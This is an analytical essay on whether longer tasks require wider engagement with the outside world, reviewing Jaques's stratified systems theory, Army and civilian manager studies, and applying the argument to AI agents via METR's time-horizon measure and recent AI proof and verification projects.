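Zaccaro concludes that the Army studies give limited support for seven distinct levels. He sees better evidence for a broader difference between leaders at the top, who plan about six to nine years ahead, and those below them, who plan about two to six. Even this boundary is unclear, since one-star generals typically planned 6.7 years ahead. He accepts that higher-ranking leaders deal more often with outsiders, do more to build networks and consensus, and need to know more about the world. But he finds little evidence that they need twenty-year horizons to do their jobs well.

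None of the studies compared a general's horizon or outside contacts with how well his organization performed. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence that a wide job requires a long horizon. If two generals had equally wide jobs and did equally well, but one planned five years ahead and the other twenty, the longer horizon would be optional. The interviews also don't test the causal-map argument, because they recorded which subjects generals thought they had to understand, but not how the generals connected those subjects.

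Harris and Lucas used stratified systems theory to guide both the interviews and the analysis, and they expected four-star generals to have longer horizons and to look outwards more. These expectations would tend to bias the results towards the theory. The finding that typical planning times were nearly flat across ranks is more credible because it went against them. The widening of scope is less certain where it depends on interpreting comments than where it comes from official reporting lines.

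Defenders of the theory can reply that typical planning is the wrong measure, since time-span depends only on the longest task. The theory does fairly well on that basis, because the average maximum falls within the predicted range for two- and three-star generals and is only a year short of it for four-star generals. Markessini and colleagues calculated the maximum only after the typical figures had failed to fit, which would normally be suspicious. But the definition of time-span was much older than the study, so they had not invented a new measure to rescue the theory.

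The reply is weaker than it looks because Markessini and colleagues took the maximum to show what a person was capable of rather than what the post required. In Jaques's terms, that would make it a time-horizon and not a time-span. The Army might promote people who can think nineteen years ahead and then give them work that rarely calls for it. The researchers would have had to ask the people who assigned the work whether the four-star posts had such long tasks, and for many of these posts those people included the Secretary of Defense. The published figures also do not show whether a general's longest plan and his outside contacts came from the same part of the job.

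## Civilian managers and specialists, and roles where horizon and scope come apart

The Army researchers were looking for a pattern that stratified systems theory had predicted, while most researchers who studied civilian managers just wanted to know what the jobs involved. They generally found that senior managers do more long-range planning and have broader concerns. But they rarely asked how many years ahead a manager worked, and several combined long-range planning and breadth in a single score.

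### Surveys of managers' jobs

In 1959 Hemphill surveyed 93 executives at three levels in five organizations about their duties. One dimension, or group of duties that tend to occur in the same jobs, was long-range planning. By the definition Zaccaro quotes, people who score high on it think systematically about the company's future and have broad concerns, including labor relations, the development of managers, solvency, possible new businesses and legislation. Executives at higher levels scored higher on this dimension.

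Hemphill found distant objectives and broad concerns in the same jobs, which is fairly good evidence because he was not testing Jaques's theory. But someone who plans a single product ten years ahead could get the same middling score as someone who handles a dozen urgent problems this year, so we cannot use the score to estimate how often either kind of job occurs.

In Tornow and Pinto (1976), senior managers scored more than one standard deviation above the average on planning strategy for products, marketing and finance, while middle and lower managers scored more than half a standard deviation below it. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen senior manager would outscore a middle manager at least about 85% of the time. No other part of the job separated senior managers so clearly from both groups below them. However, this score covers three fields of business as well as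 long-range thinking.

Other surveys gave weaker or less specific results. Mahoney, Jerdee and Carroll (1965) classified 452 managers by their main activity and found that the share of planners was highest at the top. Haas, Porat and Vaughn (1969) found smaller differences between levels. Baehr (1992) surveyed 1,358 managers and found that setting the organization's objectives was a distinctive part of executives' jobs in every type of organization except professional ones. Professionals in those organizations may set some of the objectives themselves, which would make rank a poor guide to how far ahead a specialist works.

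Mumford, Campion and Morgeson (2007), in *The leadership skills strataplex*, asked 1,023 employees of an American government agency with posts in 156 countries what skills their jobs required. The jobs were junior, middle or senior. Strategic skills included imagining how a system should work, noticing when it had changed, and working out the long-term results of a change in operations. The need for these skills correlated 0.34 with job level, or 0.25 after allowing for the employee's specialty and location. The need for business skills, such as managing money and equipment, rose about as much with level.

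Part of the 0.34 may reflect a tendency to rate senior jobs as demanding in every way. Employees' ratings for strategic and interpersonal skills had a correlation of 0.70. Among employees who gave the same interpersonal rating, the correlation between strategic skills and level would be only about 0.17. The survey didn't measure horizon, but it had separate questions about foreseeing long-term results and noticing changes in a system. Comparing those two answers among employees at the same level would test the link between horizon and scope better than comparing levels does.

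### Goodman's test of time-span

Unlike these surveys, Goodman's 1967 study directly tested Jaques's theory. According to Zaccaro, Goodman surveyed 169 managers at six levels of one company. Besides the two psychological measures that Craddock criticized, he used two measures of the job: how far ahead it allowed the manager to plan, and how much working time the manager spent planning.

One of the psychological measures, the value managers placed on the future, was unrelated to their level. The other three correlated with level at between 0.20 and 0.47. These correlations were too large to attribute to chance, but Goodman thought them too small to support the distinctions Jaques drew between levels.

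Craddock's objection does not apply to the correlation of 0.47, which comes from one of the measures of the job. That correlation is still much lower than his average of 0.87 for time-span and rank. Random errors in the questionnaire answers would have weakened it, but they would have to make up about 70% of the variation in the answers to reduce a true correlation of 0.87 to 0.47.

Answers to a single question may be that unreliable. Interviewers may also have inflated the higher correlations, because they usually knew a job's rank while looking for its longest task. Goodman's result does not settle which explanation is right, but it suggests that the strong link between time-span and rank depends partly on the interview method.

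### How much executive work is long-term

Kraut, Pedigo and colleagues (1989) found that fewer executives than middle managers rated planning and allocating resources as highly important. Zaccaro points out that the question combined planning with allocating. In stratified systems theory, executives plan and acquire resources, and the managers below them allocate those resources. Executives could therefore have rated the combined item lower because they allocate less, even if they plan more.

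Isenberg's case studies are harder to explain away because he found that even very senior managers gave most of their attention to carrying out strategy rather than forming it. Henry Mintzberg had reached a similar conclusion after following five chief executives for a week each. They ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology firm and a maker of consumer goods. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. *Note—Mintzberg was Right!* describes a repeat of the study with four other top managers that supported his findings in all important respects.

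A week of observing how executives spend their time can't show how long their longest task is, because a nine-minute phone call may be part of an acquisition that takes three years. Mintzberg wrote, in a passage reproduced on the bookselling site Biblio, that he was more interested in the pace of the work than in how issues unfold over the long term. His study is therefore consistent with very long time-spans, though it counts against the idea that executives spend most of their day on long-range thinking.

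Kotter (1982) interviewed fifteen general managers and pieced together the kind of agenda they formed in their first year in the job. It reached up to twenty years ahead, but only the short- and medium-term parts were detailed. A vague aim twenty years away has no target date, so Jaques would not have counted it as a task. These managers may have looked very far ahead but had much shorter time-spans.

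Judge and Spitzfaden (1995) asked whether longer horizons help a company. They interviewed chief executives and senior research managers at eight companies, where strategic projects lasted between 5 and 8.5 years on average. Average project length was unrelated to financial performance, but the four companies with the widest mix of long and short projects outperformed the other four. Eight companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests executives may need a range of horizons more than a long average one.

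The evidence that planning in general helps is better. Miller and Cardinal (1994) combined 26 studies and, after allowing for differences in method, found correlations of 0.50 between planning and growth and 0.43 between planning and profitability. The link with profitability was stronger in turbulent environments. This seems to contradict Streufert and Swezey, who thought long-range planning useful mainly in stable environments, but it may not, because they objected to long, inflexible plans and Miller and Cardinal did not clearly separate long plans from short ones.

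### Outside contacts

Executives in the survey by Kraut and colleagues considered it much more important than other managers did to follow the business environment, including economic and social trends. This kind of breadth therefore rose with level, while the importance of planning and allocation fell. The planning question was too crude to prove that horizon and scope moved in opposite directions, but the greater breadth evidently did not depend on executives giving planning more weight.

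The pattern also varies between types of organization. Hambrick (1981) found that managers at higher levels monitored the environment more in colleges and insurance companies, but not in hospitals. This may be because doctors and other hospital specialists have to follow outside developments whatever their rank.

Promotion may explain part of the link between outside contacts and rank. Luthans, Rosenkrantz and Hennessey (1985) observed 52 managers and found that those who dealt more with outsiders had risen faster. In later work, Luthans found a weaker connection between such contacts and how well a manager's unit performed. If contacts help people get promoted, senior managers will have more contacts even if their jobs don't require them. Zaccaro notes that quick promotion could also lead to more contacts.

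Dollinger (1984) found better evidence that dealing with outsiders helps a business. Among 82 owners who ran their own companies, those who spent more of their time with outsiders had higher sales, even after he allowed for the company's age, size and type. The number of contacts made no difference. Counting outside parties may therefore be a poor measure of scope, since an owner with five important customers may spend more time with outsiders than one with fifty acquaintances.

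### Research, sales and production

Comparing departments instead of ranks reduces the effect of promotion on the link between horizon and scope. In 1967 Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared the sales, research and production departments of six organizations in one industry. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Quotewise's *Paul R. Lawrence*, the departments differed in formal structure, goals, attitudes to time and ways of dealing with people. These differences were related to the part of the environment each department faced.

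Research staff looked furthest ahead, since a new material may take years to affect profits. Sales and production staff found out much sooner whether they had done well. Lawrence and Lorsch asked when work would affect results, which is closer to horizon than to time-span because it doesn't depend on an assigned deadline.

They did not measure scope, but the nature of the work suggests that scope need not vary with horizon across departments. A salesperson may deal with dozens of customers about orders due this month, while a research chemist may work for years with a few colleagues and a narrow scientific literature. The invented company below illustrates how the two could differ.

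| Department | Job | Longest task | Outside parties dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Representative | 3 months | 40 |
| Sales | Director | 2 years | 60 |
| Production | Supervisor | 3 months | 5 |
| Production | Director | 3 years | 15 |
| Research | Scientist | 4 years | 4 |
| Research | Director | 8 years | 20 |

In every department, the director has a longer task and deals with more outside parties than the subordinate. Yet across all six jobs, the correlation between task length and number of outside parties is about −0.2. Horizon and scope therefore appear to rise together within each department but show almost no connection when departments are ignored. A different measure of scope, such as budget, might change the result again.

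Lawrence and Lorsch also found that the organizations performed better when both the differences between departments and the coordination among them suited the environment. A sample of six is too small to prove much, but the finding makes sense. A research department can ignore this month's customers only if somebody else makes sure that its work eventually leads to something customers will buy.

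Recent management research on time mostly addresses other questions. *Time as a Research Lens* (Blagoev, Hernes and colleagues, 2024) reviews 259 articles from leading management journals. It places time horizons in a group of 117 articles that treat time as a resource, mainly in work on strategy, competition, top management teams and innovation. Studies of top teams can compare companies, but they cannot show how a director's horizon differs from a supervisor's. The review also excluded articles purely about individuals, so it may have missed surveys that compare managers at different levels.

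### Long work in a narrow field

The mathematician Andrew Wiles probably comes as close as any well-known researcher to having a long horizon and a narrow scope. In 1986 he learned of a result that connected Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than 300 years old, with a modern conjecture. He dropped unrelated research and worked on a proof at Princeton for about seven years, mostly in secret. He had no team to coordinate and did not need to think about politics, markets or suppliers.

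Wiles had no time-span in Jaques's sense for this work, because no manager had assigned it or set a date. But he was working towards an outcome he knew might be many years away, so he had a long horizon. His case counts against a strict rule that long horizons require wide scope, because the extra years meant learning more mathematics but not dealing with many more kinds of things.

Even so, he had outside help. Princeton paid his salary and did not demand quick results. At a conference in 1991, his former supervisor told him about a method that became central to his attempt. After he announced the proof in 1993, a colleague checking it asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles fixed the gap the following year with a former student, Richard Taylor. His own scope remained narrow by most standards, but the proof depended on a university and a community of mathematicians.

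The wheat trial at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, has lasted much longer. John Bennet Lawes, a landowner who manufactured fertilizer, and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert began it in 1843 to compare the effects of fertilizers and manure. Researchers have sown wheat on all or part of the same field every year since. The question is narrow, and so is most of the work, which consists of treating the plots, harvesting them and recording the yields.

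No one working on a trial that has run for more than 180 years has a task of that length. Spreading the fertilizer takes days, and an annual report takes a year at most. The long task belongs to whoever decides to keep a treatment unchanged so that later scientists can use the results. This decision requires a long horizon, though it may take only a few hours a year.

The trial also could not stay isolated. Lawes paid for it himself at first and in 1889 endowed a trust with £100,000 to continue the research. Workers originally weeded the plots by hand, but labor became scarce during and after the First World War, and in the 1920s the station began leaving sections of the field unsown in turn to control weeds. In the late 1960s it switched to modern short-stemmed wheat so that the results would remain useful to farmers. A scientist running the trial for a year or two could have ignored the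 labor market and the breeding of new varieties, but over a century someone had to take account of both, as we would expect from the causal-map argument.

### Short tasks with wide scope

September 11, 2001, was Ben Sliney's first day as national operations manager at the command center of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. After a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon, he ordered all aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, most within a few hours. The order involved airlines, airports and control centers across the country, and many flights from Europe had to divert to Canada.

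Few people ever have a wider task than Sliney's, yet its horizon was only hours. The delegation argument helps explain this, since the control centers could all act at the same time. Sliney could also work to such a short horizon because other people had spent decades putting in place the radar, radios, procedures and trained controllers that the centers relied on.

An operations manager who handles emergencies may also have to revise procedures or train staff over many months, which would give the job a much longer time-span than any single emergency. An analyst who looked only at the emergencies would make the job seem more of an exception to the link between horizon and scope than it is.

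More ordinary jobs can also have a short horizon and a broad scope. In the agency that Mumford and colleagues studied, public relations staff helped American citizens, dealt with foreign officials and processed official documents. Someone who helps a traveler replace a lost passport may have to contact the police, an airline and a foreign ministry before the traveler's flight the next day. This work involves many outside parties, but it probably requires much less understanding of how they affect each other than a ten-year plan would.

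### Support from other people

Someone whose job has a long horizon but narrow scope usually depends on others for money, staff and protection from interruptions. The project as a whole needs wide scope, even though the person doing the central work does not. The lieutenant generals who shielded their subordinates from outside disturbances divided the work this way, as do universities when they give a scientist a permanent post.

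Wiles's case is good evidence that a person can pursue a distant goal with a narrow scope, but poor evidence that a long project can succeed if nobody deals with the outside world. To test that stronger claim, a researcher would have to compare similar projects with and without outside support and see whether the lack of support hurt long projects more than short ones.

The test counts only the support that somebody has to keep arranging because the project is long. All work depends on electricity, food and a functioning legal system, so counting those too would give every project an enormous scope, even one that takes an afternoon, and make the test meaningless.

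Suppose, for example, that a twelve-year study relies on three-year research grants and each renewal has a 70% chance of success. The study needs three renewals after the first grant, so it has only about a 34% chance of keeping its funding to the end. A three-year study needs only the first grant. The scientist on the longer study has to spend time persuading funders or needs a colleague who will do it.

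An endowment changes this by providing the money at the start. Lawes's trust made later scientists less dependent on persuading a new patron every few years, although the station also came to rely on public funds. So a long project may need someone with wide scope only at the start and at a few points later. An average over the whole project would not show this, and neither would interviews with the scientists in a quiet year.

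People who divide the work also have to communicate. An administrator who handles funding and staff has to know enough about a field trial to realize that a new tractor or a different seed supplier could spoil decades of comparisons, so the scientist has to explain which conditions must stay the same. The scientist can leave most outside matters to the administrator, but still has to recognize when an outside change could affect the experiment.

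## The inference from human roles to AI agents

The human evidence invites an argument about AI agents. No author seems to have drawn it explicitly from Jaques, but it would naturally run like this:

1. Across human roles, horizon and scope rise together.
2. They rise together because long tasks need wide scope.
3. The need comes from the tasks themselves, not from human limits or from hierarchy.
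4. The length of an AI agent's task is the same kind of quantity as the horizon of a human role.
5. So agents that take on longer tasks will need more world engagement.

If any of the first four statements is false, the human evidence doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true for another reason. Someone who gave each statement a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 24% chance.

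### What the human studies can support

Horizon and scope rise together fairly consistently within a single hierarchy, less clearly among the Army's generals, and only weakly across departments and professions. That is probably enough to start the argument.

The claim that long tasks *need* wide scope has much weaker support, because promotion and delegation could produce most of the same pattern. Jaques's account of complexity supports the claim only if the factors a task depends on change over time. *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* lists several features of a complex task, but only the rate of change is directly linked to time. Suppose a task depends on twenty factors, and one of them changes each year on average. The chance of a change during a one-month task is about 8%, while a five-year task will involve about five changes. If the factors never changed, the five-year task would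 be no more complex than the one-month task on this account.

### Human limits and the limits of agents

Jaques thought that levels of work correspond to levels of human capacity. Global RO's *The Practice of Managerial Leadership*, a condensed book on his theory, therefore includes matching people's capability to their roles, along with time-span, in its account of good organization. If firms have layers partly because each person can handle only so much complexity, an AI system with different limits might need different layers or none. United Nations University's *AI organizations without managers* asks what should remain of hierarchy if people built it to work around a human constraint.

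An agent opening the production director's new assembly line could do the design, purchasing and training plans itself, so it would have fewer departments to coordinate. But it would still have to buy the machines from suppliers and wait for the electricians. Human limits therefore explain breadth inside the organization better than they explain contact with outsiders. This helps the argument, since its conclusion is only about world engagement.

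In a discussion of Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay critical of using task length to measure AI, one commenter points out that working memory limits much of what people can do. This limit might hardly matter to aliens with vastly larger memories, and the commenter thinks AI models are in much the same position. An agent that can hold a thousand pages of contracts in working memory may not need a lawyer to summarize them, but it still needs access to the contracts.

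Agents also usually start without an experienced employee's knowledge of the organization. In a small test for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An agent is more like the contractor at first, so it may need wide access to records and colleagues even for a short task. In this example, knowing more of the context makes the task shorter, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

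### How METR measures task length

The claim that AI task length is the same kind of quantity as a human horizon is the most doubtful part of the argument, because the usual measure of AI task length does not count calendar time. That measure, the 50% time horizon, is published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time a human expert takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

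Kwa and colleagues introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the right type of file from four names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours would count as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

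AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = σ((log *h* − log *t*) × β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its predicted chance of success is 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon and close to the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

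METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

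The resulting horizons are approximate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

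The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

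Applying the method to people shows how much it differs from Jaques's. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their human testers, they got a time horizon of about an hour and a half. The researchers consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early on hard tasks. But even eight hours, the most METR would pay them for on a single task, is very short by Jaques's standards. Many of these professionals had presumably held jobs with time-spans of months or years.

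### Four measures of task length

The length of an agent's task could mean at least four things. Calendar time runs from the start of the task to the outcome, and Jaques measured this after he adopted target dates. The labour replaced is the time a human expert would need to do the work. The agent's running time is how long the software works. The time without review is how long the operator leaves the agent alone before checking the results, which is close to what Jaques measured in 1956.

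METR's time horizon measures the human labour an AI agent can replace. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Writing for METR nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning labour in which each part depends on the parts before it. By this standard, a thousand separate one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a complex system can be one long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

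Two invented tasks show how far the four measures can diverge. In one, an agent runs a five-year field trial of wheat. It plans the plots, orders seed each autumn and analyzes each harvest, while farm staff do the physical work. The agent's share would take a human expert about 40 hours. In the other, an agent takes three days to prove a mathematical theorem that would take an expert 2,000 hours.

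| Measure | Field trial | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time to the outcome | 5 years | 3 days |
| Human labour replaced | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Agent's running time | 4 hours, spread over 5 years | 3 days |
| Time without review | 1 year, if the operator reads a report after each harvest | 3 days |

The proof takes 50 times as much human labour as the trial, but the trial takes about 600 times as much calendar time. METR counts 167 working hours as a month, so the proof would be a twelve-month task and the trial about a week's work. Jaques used calendar time, so he would have placed the trial on the border between Strata IV and V, and the proof in Stratum I.

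The trial also has the wider scope. It depends on seed suppliers, farm staff, a landowner and the weather, while the proof needs little more than a computer and the mathematical literature. In this pair, the task with the wider scope takes more calendar time but replaces less labour. One pair of invented tasks cannot show which pattern is more common, but it shows that evidence about calendar time does not automatically apply to labour.

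Scholl questions whether time measures difficulty by comparing Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl sees no sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The comparison also gives reason to question whether time measures scope. Amundsen's project was shorter, but he needed a ship, a crew and supplies, and he had to contend with the ice, while Shannon mostly needed to think.

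An agent's speed matters too, because outside events happen in calendar time. A supplier with a 1% monthly chance of failing is a real risk to a person who spends a year on a project, but an agent that does the same work in three days faces a risk of about 0.1%. For tasks that are long only because people work slowly, a faster agent may therefore need to watch less of the world than a person would. It cannot shorten the field trial, because the wheat still needs a season to grow.

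Longer labour might still bring wider scope for other reasons. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's tasks for "messiness" on 16 features and found that longer tasks tended to be messier. Some of these features involve the surroundings, such as an environment that changes by itself or an opponent that exploits mistakes, but others, such as the lack of any way to check an answer, do not. None of the tasks involved other autonomous agents, and most took place in surroundings that stayed the same unless the agent changed them. So although the tasks ranged from about a second to 30 hours of human labour, they stayed fairly narrow in scope, mainly because the researchers chose self-contained ones.

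The time without review is even harder to infer from METR's figures. The paper's main author asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an agent can replace a person on a three-year project while getting the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback. METR had no tasks in which a person and an agent interacted, so the author concludes that there is no right answer. In practice, the operator decides how often to check. If the operator looked at the proof every evening, the time without review would fall from three days to one, and the other three measures would stay the same.

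### A task or a whole role

The human evidence is about roles, but an operator can give an agent a task without the rest of a role. Jaques's plant manager had to plan a five-year extension and also run a factory, and much of the breadth of his job came from running the factory. An agent could plan the extension while somebody else ran the factory. It would have the same time-span as the manager but a narrower scope.

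A METR time horizon describes what an agent can do, rather than a role or a task, so its closest counterpart in Jaques's theory is a person's time-horizon. Jaques considered that a general capacity, whereas an agent's horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found that in some domains AI could replace only seconds or minutes of human work. In visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software.

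The distinction also explains why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job whose tasks take less than a day. METR points out that most jobs involve other people and have results that a program cannot score. The writer Benjamin Todd adds in *The most important graph in AI* that someone in a real job first has to work out what needs doing. Even getting a shelf installed means choosing a design that suits the room, hiring a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the work.

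The breadth comes from being responsible for the whole result, not from the length of the task, since the shelf takes only a few hours of anyone's time. If the householder had already chosen the shelf and hired the contractor, checking the work would be a narrow task. An operator who moves an agent from separate tasks to a whole role may therefore widen its scope a lot without giving it longer tasks. If operators also tend to give whole roles to the agents they trust with long tasks, horizon and scope will rise together among agents much as they do among promoted managers.

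### Access an agent needs and access it gets

An agent needs access to something if its task would fail without it, but operators may well grant more than that. To order seed for the trial, an agent has to message one supplier and spend up to a fixed sum. The operator may find it quicker to connect the agent to a whole mailbox and a company credit card than to set up narrow permissions. Anyone who surveyed agents in use would record this as wide scope, although the task needed very little of it. Access beyond what the task requires is no evidence that agents *need* more world engagement, which is the conclusion of the argument from human roles.

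Some tasks that look narrow need wide access. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* considers why people still write their own emails when AI can write a plausible one in seconds. To answer an email about a job, an agent has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. To follow up on a conversation, it has to know what the two people said. Full automation might require recording in-person conversations, which would raise privacy problems. These emails take only minutes to write, so they show that a short task can need broad scope.

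Operators may give an agent more access for longer tasks because it is convenient, even when those tasks don't require more. Suppose one step in twenty requires a permission the agent doesn't have. A 20-step task will stop about once for the operator's approval, and a 400-step task about 20 times. Approving each request separately would keep the agent's access narrow, but an operator who has already approved ten will be tempted to approve everything in advance, including many things the agent would never have asked for.

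An agent's needs also depend on what the operator is willing to do instead. A person can send orders for the agent, or give it a copy of the sales records instead of a live connection. The agent might also manage without the information but take much longer, like the contractor who spent 81 minutes on a five-minute repair. "Needed" therefore often means needed to do the work at an acceptable speed and cost. A developer who wants to keep an agent's scope narrow can accept some delay, so a strong need is one that remains even when the operator tolerates delay.

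### Outcomes that depend on other people

The best argument for expecting agents to follow the human pattern is that an outcome depends on the same things whoever does the work. The success of the wheat trial depends on the weather, seed supply, the landowner and pesticide rules, and none of these changes when an agent replaces an agronomist. A more capable agent might finish a proof sooner, but it cannot make wheat grow faster or be sure in March what the landowner will decide in October.

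Ashby's law applies to machines as well as people. Over five years, the trial may lose a supplier, a field worker or a permitted pesticide, and somebody has to notice each loss and find a replacement.

Information also goes out of date. Suppose that 2% of what the agent knows about prices, suppliers and regulations becomes wrong every month. About 0.2% of it would be wrong after three days, and about 70% after five years. An agent with a fixed copy of the data could safely finish a three-day task, but in a five-year task it would order seed from firms that had closed. The need for fresh information grows with calendar time, and greater intelligence removes only part of it. A very capable agent might forecast prices better than any person, but it cannot deduce from old records that a supplier's warehouse burned down last week.

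The agent can avoid some later contact with outsiders by making commitments at the start, such as a five-year lease on the field. Lawes did much the same for Rothamsted's funding by endowing a trust. Such commitments still require dealing with outsiders once, and they protect only against problems that somebody foresaw. They work less well in a competitive market, where rivals respond to what the agent does and can undercut a product sold under a fixed five-year plan.

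This reasoning supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. When an outcome depends on markets, people or institutions, an agent responsible for it will probably need more world engagement as the calendar time to that outcome gets longer. This doesn't apply to the proof, however many hours of human labour it replaces. A rise in METR's time horizon therefore doesn't by itself imply that agents need wider access, though it may lead companies to give them work that requires it. Todd argues that most valuable work consists of ill-defined projects that involve other people and take days or weeks. If he is right, customers will often want agents for tasks in which horizon and scope grow together.

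Kwa and colleagues suggest another way that more labour could lead to wider scope. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month, once they have learned how the company works. An agent that could handle a month of labour might learn an organization in the same way and then take on work that depends on that knowledge. But to learn this, it would need access to the organization's records and probably to its staff.

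Even when the outcome depends on outsiders, the agent does not have to deal with all of them directly. In the wheat trial, a farm manager could place the orders, talk to the landowner and send the agent a monthly summary, leaving the agent in direct contact with only one person. But world engagement includes drawing information from outside, and the agent would still need the summaries for five years. It could also respond only to changes that the manager noticed and thought worth reporting.

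## Observations of AI agents on long tasks

AI agents have finished projects that would take experts years, mostly narrow ones in mathematics and software. Agents that have to deal with customers and suppliers have had much less consistent results.

### Mathematical proofs

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) built a research system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2009, on the third day of a run. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the problem with a dial wired to many on-off switches. If the dial's reading varies a lot across settings, and no group of switches that act together is too large, then at least one switch must move the reading noticeably. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

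PSI's system ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model on PSI's infrastructure to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result. Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have since understood the proof. He doesn't know how much PSI's system added to the model.

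The task required very little from the outside world. The proof builds on published ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and the system needed Lean to check it. Speed also helped to keep the scope narrow, because three days leave little time for anyone else to publish. A person who had spent years on the conjecture would have had to follow the work of four other researchers, who proved a special case in August 2026.

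Over eleven days in August 2026, Anthropic ran a larger project in which dozens of Claude agents turned Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean could check. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. A human-led project at Imperial College London has funding until 2029 only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. People at Anthropic occasionally told the agents which part to do first, but according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and only one line of code, the statement of the theorem. The agents did reuse human work, including 106 files adapted from the Imperial project and another earlier one.

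The agents had more trouble with coordination than with access. In the first attempts they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next. An agent working on one theorem could rely on the statements of the theorems below it without reading their proofs, much as the manager of one repair shop needs only the other shop's average. The project therefore fits Simon's account of long work, in which there are more units to coordinate but no new kinds of causal factor. Working in isolation also led the agents to duplicate work. By Claude's count, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word.

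The Fermat project also shows that scope depends on what the agent must deliver. Moving the finished proof to a version of Lean three releases later changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. Keeping a proof running for five years would therefore require keeping up with Lean's developers, which is unnecessary for a proof that is only promised by next week. Getting the proof into Mathlib, the community's shared library, would require even more contact with people. Mathlib had over 2,600 open contributions in mid-2026, and contributors are expected to understand everything an AI has written for them.

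### Software verification

In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic and the startup Theorem carried out the project in a few weeks, while such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, although that proof established much more than the absence of crashes.

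EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic restated 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests as mathematical properties that had to hold for every input under 64 megabytes. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker, verified them.

Here people deliberately isolated the domain from outside changes. Real programs run on operating systems that change, alongside other programs that compete for memory. The proofs instead use a model with one single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a fixed description of Linux. The model cannot change while Claude works, but the proofs' guarantee holds only within it. Claude also fixed some of the bugs it found, but those fixes protect users only if the libraries' maintainers adopt them.

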